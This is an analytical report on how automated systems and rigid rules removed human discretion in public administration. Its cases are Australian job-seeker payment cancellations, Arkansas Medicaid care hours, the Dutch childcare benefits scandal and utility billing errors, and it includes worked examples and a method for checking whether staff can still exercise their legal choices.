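- September 2023: outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate matter point out the problem.
- March 2024: DEWR receives draft legal advice.
- 4 July 2024: the Secretary pauses the cancellations, without a public announcement.
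- 27 November 2024: DEWR tells the Ombudsman's office.
- 26 February 2025: the Secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected.
- 5 June 2025: DEWR begins contacting them.

The fault went unnoticed for about 17 months, then continued for almost ten more after DEWR had been warned. DEWR took nearly six weeks to formally request initial advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but by March 2024 DEWR knew enough to act. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

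Pausing the cancellations would have risked much less harm than continuing them. If DEWR had paused them and the lawyers had then found them lawful, some people would have kept a few weeks' benefit that they might otherwise have lost. Because DEWR continued the cancellations, people already living below the poverty line went at least four weeks without payment. Nearly half of the people affected were First Nations Australians, who made up 16% of those using the provider-run service.

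The pause also did not cover payment reductions, which DEWR did not pause until March 2025, even though section 42AF(2) covers both reductions and cancellations and the amendment had made both discretionary. A separate pause, in September 2024, covered people who had failed to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. Another 45 people then had their payments cancelled despite this pause, much as Robodebt collection calls had continued after an official ordered a stop. DEWR attributed the cancellations to errors in its internal processes.

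In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was also still sending letters warning people that their next failure might lead to cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the standard cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons and put the right of review in small print. Readers could not have known from the letter that an officer could have chosen differently.

### Compensation and the restart in 2026

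By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,450 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process unfair. Although the agencies had made the error, anyone DEWR had not recommended for payment had to supply more evidence to dispute that, in some cases about events more than three years earlier. People who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

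The same report criticises suspending payments automatically before an officer considers the case. In the Penalty Zone, a payment stops as soon as a provider reports a failure, while people in the earlier zones get five business days to respond. Since officers rejected 27% of the reported failures, many people lost access to their money while waiting for a decision in their favour. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review this process, ideally by giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days.

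The Point (2026) reported in January that A$44 million from the government for fixing known problems would go largely to "human decision-makers". Penalties began to return on 26 October 2026. According to The Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026), the first two penalties were suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks, and full operation was planned by early 2027. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) were not among these first two.

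In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that the restored rules allow payments to be cancelled without human oversight. The group campaigns against the penalties, so its claim needs testing against the new system. The test is urgent because many payments could be cancelled. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) put cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause.

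The 2022 amendments had also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and accessibility. This legal safeguard was still missing that August. DEWR had drafted a framework by 2023 but put it off to await wider government reforms. More than four years after Parliament imposed the duty, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, by DEWR's new head, Simon Duggan, still described consultations on the digital framework as upcoming.

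### Arkansas: when the rule removes the choice

In Arkansas, the agency's own rule took away nurses' choice over how many hours of home care to grant. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled and older people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours. From January 2016, the nurse still visited and asked questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in a group, and the group determined the hours. The nurse could no longer grant more hours, even after seeing that someone needed more help.

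*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes the effect on Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed. She received 56 hours of care a week until her 2016 assessment, when the algorithm reduced this to 32.

Litigation by Legal Aid of Arkansas exposed two errors in the software. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and had miscoded cerebral palsy. Lecher reported that the second error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. The nurses had met these people and knew their diagnoses, but had no power to correct the results.

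The courts decided the case on narrower grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the use of the algorithm. In May 2018, a trial judge ruled against the agency because it had adopted the rule without giving the public proper notice of the change. The ruling helped the people who had sued, but it did not establish that a nurse must be able to depart from a computer's result. An agency that gave proper notice could still adopt rules that leave no room for the nurse's judgement.

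### A check to run on any service

The comparison requires one person who knows the law, one who does the job, and a copy of the system where they can safely run test cases.

1. List every choice the law gives staff. Search the legislation for "may", and for phrases such as "is satisfied" and "reasonable excuse", which also call for judgement. Leave out any "may" that belongs to someone else, such as a claimant who may appeal. Then compare the list with the previous version of the rules, because a choice that has disappeared, as in Arkansas, will not show up in the current text.
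2. Find the control for each choice. Ask a member of staff to take every option on a test case, including the lenient one, and watch what the software does next. For the Australian system, the right test would have been a third failure with no excuse, where cancellation was plainly too harsh. The tester would have found no way to record the failure and keep the payment.
3. Count how often staff use each control over several months. If the count is zero, the control may be missing or hard to find, or staff may not know that they have the choice.

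For the two cases here, the results would look like this:

| Choice | Control on the screen | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a reported failure (Australia) | Yes | 27% of 18,170 cases |
| Keep the payment although there was no excuse (Australia, from April 2022) | None | Never |
| Adjust weekly care hours (Arkansas, from 2016) | None; the rule had removed the choice | Never |

The check should also include a few cases worked out by hand from the written rule. In Arkansas this could have exposed the coding errors, which a search for missing choices would not find.

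A low count is easier to interpret alongside a comparison, such as what experienced staff say they would have decided when given 50 past cases on paper without the software's answer. If they would have spared 20 of those people, but the system's records show that nobody was spared, staff don't in practice have the choice the law gives them.

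## Leaving room in the rule itself, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the case

In the Netherlands, staff reviewed many childcare benefit claims by hand, but the rule they applied left them almost nothing to decide. If a parent lacked proof for a small part of the costs, or a contract lacked a signature, the benefits office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Caseworkers could not reclaim a smaller amount, even when they could see that the mistake was innocent.

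The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and two committees of the lower house of parliament investigated it. The first committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), examines what ministers and senior officials knew. The second's, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Tweede Kamer, 2024), examines why the scandal happened and covers thirty years of fraud policy.

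### How a €600 gap became a €12,000 debt

The Dutch state has paid childcare benefit since 2005. The benefit covers part of the cost of a registered childcare centre or childminder, with the largest share for parents on the lowest incomes, and parents must pay the rest. They estimate their income and childcare costs for the coming year, and the benefits office, then part of the tax administration, pays an advance. After the year ends, the office compares the estimate with the actual income and hours of care, sets the final amount and reclaims any excess.

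In the early years the office's computers could not check claims before payment, so some parents first heard of a problem five years later. Wrong details from one year also carried over automatically into the next.

The law required a written contract with details such as the hourly price, the child's date of birth and a signature. It did not specify what should happen if one of these was missing, or if a parent had paid only part of the contribution. From late 2009 the office held that in either case the parent had no right to any benefit for that year.

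Suppose a family has childcare costs of €14,000 and receives €12,000 in benefit, which leaves €2,000 to pay. When the office checks the claim, the family has bank statements for €1,400 of its share but cannot prove the other €600. A proportional rule would recalculate the benefit on the proven costs:

- The benefit covers €12,000 ÷ €14,000, or about 85.7% of costs.
- The proven costs are €14,000 − €600 = €13,400.
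- The benefit on those costs is €13,400 × 85.7%, or about €11,486.
- The family repays €12,000 − €11,486, or about €514.

| Rule | Amount reclaimed | Monthly payment over two years |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €12,000 | €500 |
| Only the unpaid contribution, as tax officials proposed in 2014 | €600 | €25 |
| Proportional | About €514 | About €21 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office takes back about 23 times as much as under the proportional one, even though the family spent the money on childcare. The rule also hit the poorest parents hardest, because they received the largest benefits. When the office reclaimed several years at once, some debts exceeded €100,000.

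### Where the all-or-nothing rule came from

Parliament never voted for this rule. The 2024 inquiry traced it to a memo that an official at the benefits office wrote in December 2009 about parents who were not paying their own contribution. The official first argued from the dictionary definition of *tegemoetkoming*, the law's term for the benefit. The word means a contribution towards costs, so the official reasoned that a parent who bears no costs cannot be receiving one.

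The second, mathematical argument was that if parents don't pay their contribution, the real cost of the care is lower, so the benefit should be lower too. The lower benefit comes with a smaller contribution, which the parents don't pay either, so the cost falls again. The official concluded that this continues until the benefit drops below €24, the least the office would pay out.

With the figures above, that would take 41 rounds, but the reasoning is faulty. Suppose the family had paid none of its €2,000. The real cost was then the €12,000 the childminder received, and the benefit on that is about €10,286, so the family owes the difference of €1,714. Once it repays this, it has paid its one-seventh share of the real cost, and the calculation stops after one round.

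The office asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, for advice. He replied that an unpaid contribution justified a lower benefit, but that the office should judge each case on its facts. The office chose to set the benefit at zero, which he had also thought arguable for the time being, as long as parents then had a chance to show that they had borne costs.

The office then defended that choice in court. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted the office's reading in August 2011, in a case where the parent's records were poor. In December 2012 it extended the reading to parents who had proved part of their costs. The same court had already ruled in 2008 that Article 26 of the general benefits act obliged the office to recover any overpayment in full. That article does little harm on its own, since under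 a proportional rule the family would repay the full €514, but it became ruinous when combined with a rule that set the entitlement at zero.

By the end of 2012, even the responsible minister believed that he couldn't reduce what parents had to repay. In October officials warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, that parents who had used a childminding agency called De Appelbloesem might have to repay one or two years' salary. Weekers agreed in December to reclaim no more than the parents' own contribution. Two days later the court upheld full recovery, and his officials told him that he now had to follow the law. Peter Veld, who ran the tax administration, held off the recovery until June 2013 and asked the social affairs ministry to change the childcare rules, without success. He told the 2024 inquiry he had learned that an official must sometimes press the "red button" and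 refuse.

A hardship clause would have given Weekers the power he lacked. Such a clause lets officials depart from a rule when its effect on someone would be unreasonably harsh. Dutch tax law had one, and in 2004 the advisory division of the Council of State recommended one for benefits too. The cabinet replied in effect that the office had to run like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. MPs drafted an amendment but never put it to a vote.

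The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, records a more practical objection from the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, which expected a hardship clause to cause frequent appeals. Parliament adopted only a narrow clause about the assets test, which did not help a parent with a missing receipt.

### The risk model, the rule and the fraud label

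Three mechanisms caused different parts of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and each needed its own fix. Retellings often reduce them to an algorithm that accused parents of fraud and took their money.

| Mechanism | What it did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected claims for staff to review | Decide how much a parent owed |
| All-or-nothing rule | Set the benefit at zero after a small flaw | Depend on how the office had found the flaw |
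| Fraud label | Barred the parent from an affordable payment plan | Create the debt |

The office put the risk model into use over a long weekend in April 2013, days after a television report about a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits with false addresses. The model, which Deloitte helped build, learned from past claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored new claims and sent those with the highest scores to staff. It was meant to find claims likely to contain errors and could not distinguish fraudulent claims from mistaken ones, but the office used it to fight fraud.

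One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which is not a condition for receiving the benefit. The Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data. The office had removed the indicator in October 2018.

A separate filter selected anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year in benefits, which in practice meant parents with low incomes. In 2019 figures on the groups selected for review, 82% of those in the highest category had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7% of the rest. About 21% of the highest category did not have Dutch nationality, compared with under 5% of the rest. Part of the gap arises because poorer families receive larger benefits. The ministry did not give the 2024 inquiry the model's results, so it could not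 reconstruct how the model had worked, and the separate effect of the nationality indicator is unknown.

An honest parent selected for review should have had to spend an hour looking for receipts. The consequences were far worse because the person who reviewed the claim applied the all-or-nothing rule. Without the nationality indicator, the office would have spread its reviews more fairly, but it would still have demanded €12,000 from any family with a €600 gap. The rule was also more than three years older than the model.

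Many parents also came under suspicion through their childcare agencies. An anti-fraud team known as CAF investigated agencies, and the office then stopped benefits for all their clients before looking at any individual claim. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. The 2020 inquiry found no figures to support that assumption.

The tax administration applied the fraud label last, when parents asked for time to pay. Normally it set affordable monthly payments and stopped asking for the rest after two years. It could still deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. Parents it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence lost the right to this arrangement. They had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments or risk losing their car or home, and they could also be refused help with their debts.

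Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019. In a random check in 2020, 94% of the labels checked were unjustified by the standards of that time, because staff had not recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parent why. A common reason for the label was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

The 2020 inquiry also obtained a memo from February 2016 that proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without investigation, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans. It could not establish whether the office had done this, but the 2024 inquiry concluded that staff did work under such an instruction for a time. The two rules would have compounded each other for the family in the example, because a debt of €12,000 would have brought the label automatically and required payments of €500 a month, while a debt of €514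 would have been well under the limit.

### A tick box that collectors read as proof

Staff also recorded suspicions in FSV, a register that the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) used until 27 February 2020. The register had a tick box marked "1x1", which meant that a special team in the collections department should handle the person's debts individually, outside the automatic process. The benefits office ticked it to signal possible fraud that still needed assessment, but the collections department took the tick to mean proven fraud.

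*Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a study by the consulting firm PwC for the tax administration, measured the consequences using 450 files from the 9,084 people whom the benefits office had registered between 2014 and 2019. Staff had ticked the box for 4,108 of them (45%). PwC estimated that about 1,000 of these were then refused a payment plan or a voluntary debt settlement.

That number is an upper limit on the harm from the misreading. The finance ministry confirmed in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), that collectors had misunderstood the box, but added that some refusals may have had other reasons. PwC did not judge whether the suspicions were justified. The office had concluded that about 64% of those registered had received benefit they were not entitled to, but it applied its own strict rules and did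 not consider intent.

The register had no automatic link to any other system, so a tick had no effect until someone read it and acted on it. Those people could rarely check what it meant. In about 44% of cases, the office had found an overpayment but the file held no report explaining how. Staff had to piece together a person's history from about ten systems, and they almost never removed an entry after closing the case. A collector who doubted a tick would have needed the evidence behind it and the name of someone who could withdraw it, both of which a good handover record contains.

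### Ten years of failed corrections

Parents had several ways to challenge a decision, but none worked reliably. Local social services had no say, so parents had to phone a national call centre. The Venice Commission reports that staff had apparently been under instructions since 2013 not to help the parents concerned. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, whose benefit stopped without warning, told the 2024 inquiry that whenever she phoned and gave her personal number, staff said she had to pay.

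As early as August 2009, an internal memo described unrest over cases in which employees could tell that something was wrong but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. It is not clear whether they suspected the parents or the office's own decisions, but in either case they could not act on their suspicions.

The office should have decided formal objections within six weeks, but some parents waited up to 18 months. It often skipped the hearing and did not reconsider the whole decision. The office had promised that extra checks would bring in €25 million a year, and when it fell behind, it put 2,000 more people under intensive review, using staff from the objections department. It often stopped paying the benefit while an objection was pending, so that parents would not run up more debt. Some parents then had to give up work because they could no longer pay for childcare.

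#### The Ombudsman and the Palmen memo

The clearest warnings concerned the CAF 11 case, in which the office had stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used one childminding agency. Investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency. In March 2017 the office's senior legal adviser wrote an internal memo, now known as the Palmen memo, setting out the office's errors and recommending compensation. The management team decided to keep investigating parents one by one, and nobody told the state secretary, Eric Wiebes, about the advice. Parliament received the complete memo only in December 2020. According to the 2020 inquiry, the legal adviser was supposed to oversee whether the law was applied correctly but had no independent position from which to do it.

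In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families and also recommended compensation. A month later Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted his officials' account that CAF 11 was an isolated case already being resolved. The office apologized only to parents it had found entitled to the benefit, and left them to apply for damages themselves.

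By the summer of 2019, Snel knew that similar things had happened in other cases and that the office was still collecting those debts by force. He agreed to let the collection continue. It stopped in early November, after parliament insisted.

#### The courts

Unlike caseworkers, judges had the power to depart from the all-or-nothing rule, and the district court in Rotterdam did so several times. The office appealed, and the Council of State overturned every such ruling. Lower-court judges also raised the problem with the Council of State at an informal meeting, but its only response was another judgment that kept the strict interpretation without further explanation.

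The judges also had bad information. Files were often incomplete, and the office's representatives regularly told them that a parent would get a personal payment plan. This made full repayment look bearable, but the fraud label ruled out such a plan.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its approach in two judgments and applied the principle of proportionality, although the law had not changed.

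### Where the inquiries differ on blame

Both Dutch inquiries criticised all three branches of the state, but they divided the blame differently. The 2020 inquiry had about five months and a mandate limited to ministers and top officials. It concluded that the law, the benefits office and the courts had reinforced one another until parents "never had a chance". In its account, nobody took responsibility for the whole. The finance ministry ran the benefit, the social affairs ministry made the policy, and each minister could refer a problem to the other. The committee declined to comment on individual judgments, and the risk model was outside its remit.

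The 2024 inquiry went further, finding that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. It blamed MPs for passing bad laws and demanding a hard line on fraud. It was also much more severe on the Council of State. The committee reasoned that since the court could reach a proportional result in 2019 under the same law, the law had always left room for one. It also thought it serious that the court still would not admit its earlier rulings had been wrong.

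The Venice Commission was more reserved. It said it could not establish which failings had caused which harm, and it described the Netherlands as a well-functioning state with strong safeguards for the rule of law. It took most of its facts from the 2020 inquiry, so it is not an independent check on them.

The 2024 committee has the better argument about the court, but that argument is less useful for judging what officials could have done. In 2009 the office was free to choose a proportional rule, and its own lawyer had advised it to look at each case. Once the highest court had approved the strict reading, an official who reclaimed only €514 would have defied a ruling the office itself had sought. An agency that asks a court to confirm its harshest option may therefore lose the freedom to choose a milder one.

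### What changed after 2019

On 9 October 2019, two weeks before the court changed its position, Snel and his colleague at social affairs decided to work out a proportional rule. The cabinet introduced it by decree on 25 December. In 2020 parliament extended the hardship clause in the benefits act and created a compensation scheme that also covered people with a fraud label. The old text of Article 26 lapsed on 1 January 2021.

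Compensation began with the CAF 11 families, and 280 of the 287 had received it by Christmas Eve 2019. The government then extended its schemes to other groups of parents and, at the end of 2020, to the other benefits. A special recovery organisation assesses which years qualify for each parent who applies.

That arrangement depends on people coming forward. The Ministerie van Financiën reported in December 2021 that about 3,600 of the 9,084 people in PwC's study had done so. Among those who had not, about 250 had a fraud label and about 500 had been refused a debt settlement.

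The wider reforms have been slow. The cabinet's substantive reply to the 2024 inquiry, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), came more than nine months after the committee reported. The cabinet also promised yearly reports on the recommendations, but a parliamentary committee had to remind it in March 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*, a memo to the state secretary for benefits recovery. That post still existed more than six years after the first payments.

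### Does case-by-case judgement bring delay and inequality?

Weekers told the 2024 inquiry that applying the law strictly was fair because the law is the same for everyone. He had a point. The benefits office makes about eight million payments a month, and if each caseworker decides what counts as hardship, two families with the same €600 gap may repay different amounts.

From 2013 Dutch benefit agencies could reduce a fine if the person had been under severe emotional strain, but they applied the same wording differently. The agency for pensions and child benefit accepted a sudden dismissal or a child running away from home as sufficient reason. The agency for unemployment benefit did not accept even a partner's death, and one widow who reported her husband's death too late was fined €4,500.

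A hardship clause can also go unused. The social security laws allowed agencies to waive recovery for "urgent reasons", but for years the courts read this exception so narrowly that the 2024 inquiry called it a dead letter.

The evidence on delay is more mixed. The objections that took 18 months arose under the strict rule, so discretion did not cause them. A strict rule may produce more disputes, since a parent has more reason to fight a debt of €12,000 than one of €514. Compensation is a better example of slow individual treatment. From 2017 the office insisted on examining the CAF 11 parents' cases one by one, and two years later most of the problem was unresolved. In November 2019 an advisory committee recommended compensating the parents as a group, and nearly all had their money within six weeks. The later recovery work has taken far longer, but it covers many more people and more kinds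 of harm, so individual assessment may explain only part of the difference.

Much of the conflict between fairness and speed disappears if the rule is proportional. Software can work out the €514 for every family on the same day and in the same way, without anyone judging hardship. Staff can then keep their discretion for cases the formula handles badly, such as a parent whose childminding agency kept the accounts and lost them, since the law held the parent responsible for the agency's mistakes. For these cases, the benefits agency should publish examples of what counts as hardship and compare decisions between teams, so that the result depends less on who handles the case.

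The drafter of such a rule can test it before it takes effect by applying it to the smallest possible breach on the largest possible claim. For Dutch childcare benefit in 2009, that might have been one missing signature on a claim for €30,000 in a year. The drafter would have seen that the parent had to repay the full €30,000 and that no one in the benefits office had the power to ask for less.

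## Correcting an automated bill for electricity, gas or water

When an electricity, gas or water bill is wrong, the rule behind it is usually sound, but the software has applied it to a bad meter reading, the wrong price category or another customer's account. This is a simpler problem than the one behind the Dutch benefit demands, but it can still be very hard to correct. In 2012 Hydro One, Ontario's largest electricity distributor, changed an Ottawa man's meter and then charged him C$11,000 for five years of electricity he had already paid for. According to *In the Dark* (Marin, 2015), an investigation by the province's Ombudsman, he needed more than a year, some 40 calls and the Ombudsman's help to get the bill corrected.

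### What a call handler can see and change

Eight steps lead from the meter to a possible disconnection. Companies set their own limits, but the usual pattern is roughly this.

| Step | What the call handler can usually see | What the call handler can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | Past readings | Enter the customer's own reading |
| Plausibility check | That the software has blocked a reading or bill, but not always why | Ask billing staff to review it |
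| Estimate | The estimated usage, but rarely the formula | Submit a real reading, which the software may reject |
| Tariff | The customer's price category | Request a change, but seldom backdate it |
| Bill | The bill and the balance | Ask billing staff to cancel and reissue it |
| Direct debit | The amount and date of the next payment | Pause future payments or request a refund |
| Collection | The overdue balance and reminders | Offer a payment plan or ask for a hold |
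| Disconnection | The notice and the planned date | Pass the case to a supervisor |

The billing staff who make most of the corrections may work in a different system from the call handlers. Liberty, which supplies electricity, gas and water in Missouri, told the state regulator in May 2026 that its call handlers use one system and its billing staff another. Billing staff have to type their notes into both, or the call handler won't know what they did. If a customer questions high usage, the call handler can compare it with past months and check a smart meter remotely, but needs a supervisor's approval to order a meter test. If the meter is working, the customer may have to pay for the visit.

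Errors in the price category are harder to notice because the reading is correct. Hydro One charged some households its "general service" rate, which is meant for businesses, because a previous owner had run a business from the property. The category carried over to new owners, and the company did not instruct staff to ask them about it. One man had lived in his home for 20 years before the Ombudsman's office noticed the error. Hydro One changed his category but refused to adjust his past bills.

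A bill based on smart meter data can still be hard to check. Duke Energy's meters in Ohio send the company a usage figure for every 15 minutes, about 2,900 a month, but not the running total shown on the meter's display. *'They wiped me out'*, a 2024 investigation by the Cincinnati television station WCPO, describes a customer whose recorded usage rose by 80% in a month when his house stood empty for two weeks. Duke referred him to his electricity supplier and then to a company that helps manage Duke's meters. In June 2024 the state regulator ordered Duke to print on its bills the meter readings from the start and end of each month.

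### An estimate that prevents its own correction

Suppose a meter stands at 10,000 kWh and the household uses 250 kWh a month. The software receives no readings, so it estimates 600 kWh a month and bills for that at £0.30 per kWh.

| Months | Meter | Billed reading | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | £0 |
| 6 | 11,500 | 13,600 | 2,100 kWh × £0.30 = £630 |
| 12 | 13,000 | 17,200 | 4,200 kWh × £0.30 = £1,260 |

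After six months the customer phones in the true reading of 11,500. The software compares it with the last billed reading, 13,600, and rejects it because a meter should not run backwards. It keeps estimating, and the gap grows by 350 kWh every month, so no true reading will ever pass the check. Even if the estimates stopped that day, the meter would take more than eight months to reach 13,600. If the software bases new estimates on past bills, the error becomes even harder to notice, because 600 kWh a month then looks like the household's normal usage.

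Checking for misread digits is sensible, but the check goes wrong here because it compares the new reading with an estimate. Compared with the last actual reading, 11,500 is plausible because it means the customer used 1,500 kWh in six months, or 250 kWh a month. A call handler who can see which readings are estimates could work this out during the call. But to correct the bill, someone has to cancel the estimated readings, enter the true one and reissue the bills, which would reduce the six-month charge from £1,080 to £450. A call handler who can only resubmit the reading will get the same rejection.

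*Disputed usage due to estimated meter readings* (Energy Ombudsman, 2022) describes a British customer who submitted a reading of 00056 three months after a meter reader had recorded 34518. The supplier assumed that the customer's reading was a mistake and billed on estimates for six months, ignoring readings from both the customer and its own meter readers. Someone had replaced the meter with a new one that started at zero, but the supplier had not updated its records. The Ombudsman found the cause by asking the customer for the reference number on the meter and comparing it with the bill. A call handler could have asked for the number when the customer first complained.

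Blocking a bill can also harm the customer. After Hydro One failed to record another customer's new meter, its software flagged her readings as implausible and held back her bills. She heard nothing for nine months, then received an estimated bill for C$1,800. In April 2014 the company had 84,300 blocked items, known as exceptions, awaiting review. Several permanent call centre staff told Marin that only temporary staff had learned how to clear them. The backlog also led staff to release bills they should have held for correction.

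### Five utilities that changed their billing systems

Many of the worst cases began when a company moved its customers to new billing software.

| Company and start of the change | Scale | What staff could not reliably do | Who forced correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro One, Ontario, 2013 | 50,000 customers by its own count, probably over 100,000 by the Ombudsman's | See account histories or clear blocked bills | The Ombudsman |
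| ScottishPower, Britain, 2012 | Over 340,000 late final bills | Use customers' readings or carry out ombudsman decisions on time | Ofgem, the energy regulator |
| Duke Energy Ohio, 2022 | 106,453 reported errors in the first year | Keep two customers with the same name apart, in one case | The state regulator and consumer groups |
| Liberty, Missouri, 2024 | No total in the regulator's summary | See their billing colleagues' work | The state regulator |
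| Greater Western Water, Melbourne | No number in its public statement | Not stated | Not stated |

#### Hydro One and ScottishPower

Hydro One's call handlers lacked time as well as access. The average call lengthened from about five minutes to seven and a half after the new system started in May 2013. Within three months a manager was pressing the call centre to shorten calls, although a senior official there warned that this would increase complaints. One agent told Marin that colleagues hung up on customers or pretended not to see problems on their accounts. Others apparently told customers that they would have to contact the energy regulator to get a bill fixed promptly.

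Senior managers received a much more favourable picture. Hydro One's surveys showed 87% customer satisfaction for 2013, and its executives said the problems affected small percentages of customers. The company did not set up a special team for the Ombudsman's cases until February 2014, when he announced his investigation. His office received more than 10,000 complaints and helped resolve 4,142 of them. Hydro One spent over C$88 million on the recovery.

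The dispute over how many people the errors affected may be partly about who counts as affected. Hydro One's chief executive gave the lower figure, according to Global News' *Ontario Ombudsman releases report into Hydro One billing practices*. Company records from May 2014 listed 101,244 accounts affected by software defects, of which 49,894 needed corrected bills.

ScottishPower moved more than five million accounts between December 2012 and June 2014. Ofgem's *Notice of intention to impose a financial penalty* (2016) says that more than half of its bills contained inaccurate information at the worst point, in January 2014. Some customers waited up to 50 minutes on the phone. In over half of the cases Ofgem analysed, staff did not correctly record that the customer was dissatisfied, so some customers complained for months before the company's complaints process began. Ofgem learned of the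 problem from the volume of complaints, which passed one million between June 2013 and December 2015, according to BBC News' *Scottish Power to pay £18m after customer service failings*. The formal penalty was £1, but ScottishPower agreed to pay £18 million, mostly to compensate vulnerable customers, with the rest going to charity.

#### Duke and Liberty

The figure of 106,453 errors at Duke appears in *Utility Billing Errors* (2026), a page by the billing software company Tridens Technology. WCPO traced it to the Ohio regulator's staff, who took it from reports that Duke had to file. The total exaggerates how many people Duke charged wrongly, because about 52,000 of the errors were bills that lacked a message to help customers compare prices. Another 39,000 customers paid the wrong amount for certain fees, and some 3,400 received no bill for months. The total does not include about 23,000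 customers whose bills were later found to be wrong because the system had left off the cost of gas.

Tridens's figures for Liberty are less reliable. The page gives a 525% rise in complaints to the regulator, but its monthly averages of 5.6 before the change and 37.6 after it amount to a 571% rise. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Staff's Investigation Report*, filed in March 2026, confirms widespread complaints and violations of many rules after the system started on 8 April 2024, but its summary gives no complaint rate.

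The Missouri regulator had strong leverage to make Liberty improve because the company wanted to raise its electricity prices. Under a settlement the regulator approved in January 2026, Liberty had to meet standards for billing and customer service before it could raise them. In July the regulator allowed a $97 million increase; Liberty had requested $152.8 million. The regulator's chair said in KBIA's *Missouri Public Service Commission approves Liberty Utilities' monthly rate increase request* (2026) that fewer than ten of the 466,000 bills sent from January to March had problems. This is good evidence that electricity billing had improved, but it does not cover gas and water customers. In May Liberty agreed to develop similar measures for them, with results due in the second half of the year.

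Greater Western Water acknowledges that some customers have had a poor experience since its billing upgrade. It has extended its call centre hours, added callbacks and held face-to-face sessions, and it supports an independent review. These measures do not show whether staff at the sessions can correct a bill.

### Holding payments, collection and disconnection

The Consumers Council of Missouri's *Customer Wins in Liberty Electric Rate Case* describes testimony that some Liberty customers, wanting to avoid an overdue notice, paid bills they were not sure were accurate. A hold on those bills would have let them wait for an answer. A hold is effective only if it covers automatic payments, collection and disconnection, which different teams or outside companies may control.

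- Automatic payments. Duke confused Michelle Bruce of Cincinnati with a customer of the same name in Florida and cut off her electricity. It gave her a new account number but then took two payments totalling $242.17 from her bank account, and did not return the money until late May. She stopped paying, and in July Duke threatened to disconnect her again.
- Collection. A debt collector demanded C$18,000 from a man who had sold his home in Hydro One's area. The company assured him in November 2013 that it was a mistake, but the following August a second collector pursued him for the same money. He owed C$56.35.
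- Disconnection. Hydro One had a policy of not disconnecting homes in winter but kept it secret and continued to send disconnection warnings. One father of two borrowed money to pay. The company stopped sending the notices in March 2015, after the Ombudsman objected.

A broad hold also has drawbacks. Suspending collection cost Hydro One C$1.6 million a month, according to an Ontario Ombudsman fact sheet. Liberty argues that a long pause in disconnections lets arrears grow and may lead customers to think the company has forgiven their debt. When Hydro One resumed collection in late 2014, it meant to give customers with recent billing problems a 12-month exemption, but it wrongly selected 2,308 accounts and had to stop again for a few days.

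These are good reasons to put only the disputed part of a bill on hold and tell the customer what remains due. In the worked example, the customer would keep paying £75 a month for the 250 kWh actually used, while the company put the other £105 on hold. This is narrower than the pause on disputed debts that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended, but easier to apply to a household that is still using energy.

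Missouri's rules require a utility to investigate disputes promptly and to tell customers that they may complain informally to the regulator. Liberty aims to respond to urgent matters such as disconnections within 24 business hours, and to others within 48. If it counts eight-hour days, a customer without power could wait three working days for a response.

### Limits on charging for past mistakes

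Back-billing means charging a customer later for energy or water that the company failed to bill at the time. The limits differ by place:

- In Great Britain, a supplier at fault cannot charge for energy used more than 12 months earlier. Tridens listed this limit as current in July 2026.
- In Ohio, a utility may correct a bill for up to 365 days after the mistake is discovered, as consumer advocates described the law in 2025.
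- In Ontario, the limit for residential customers was two years in 2015.

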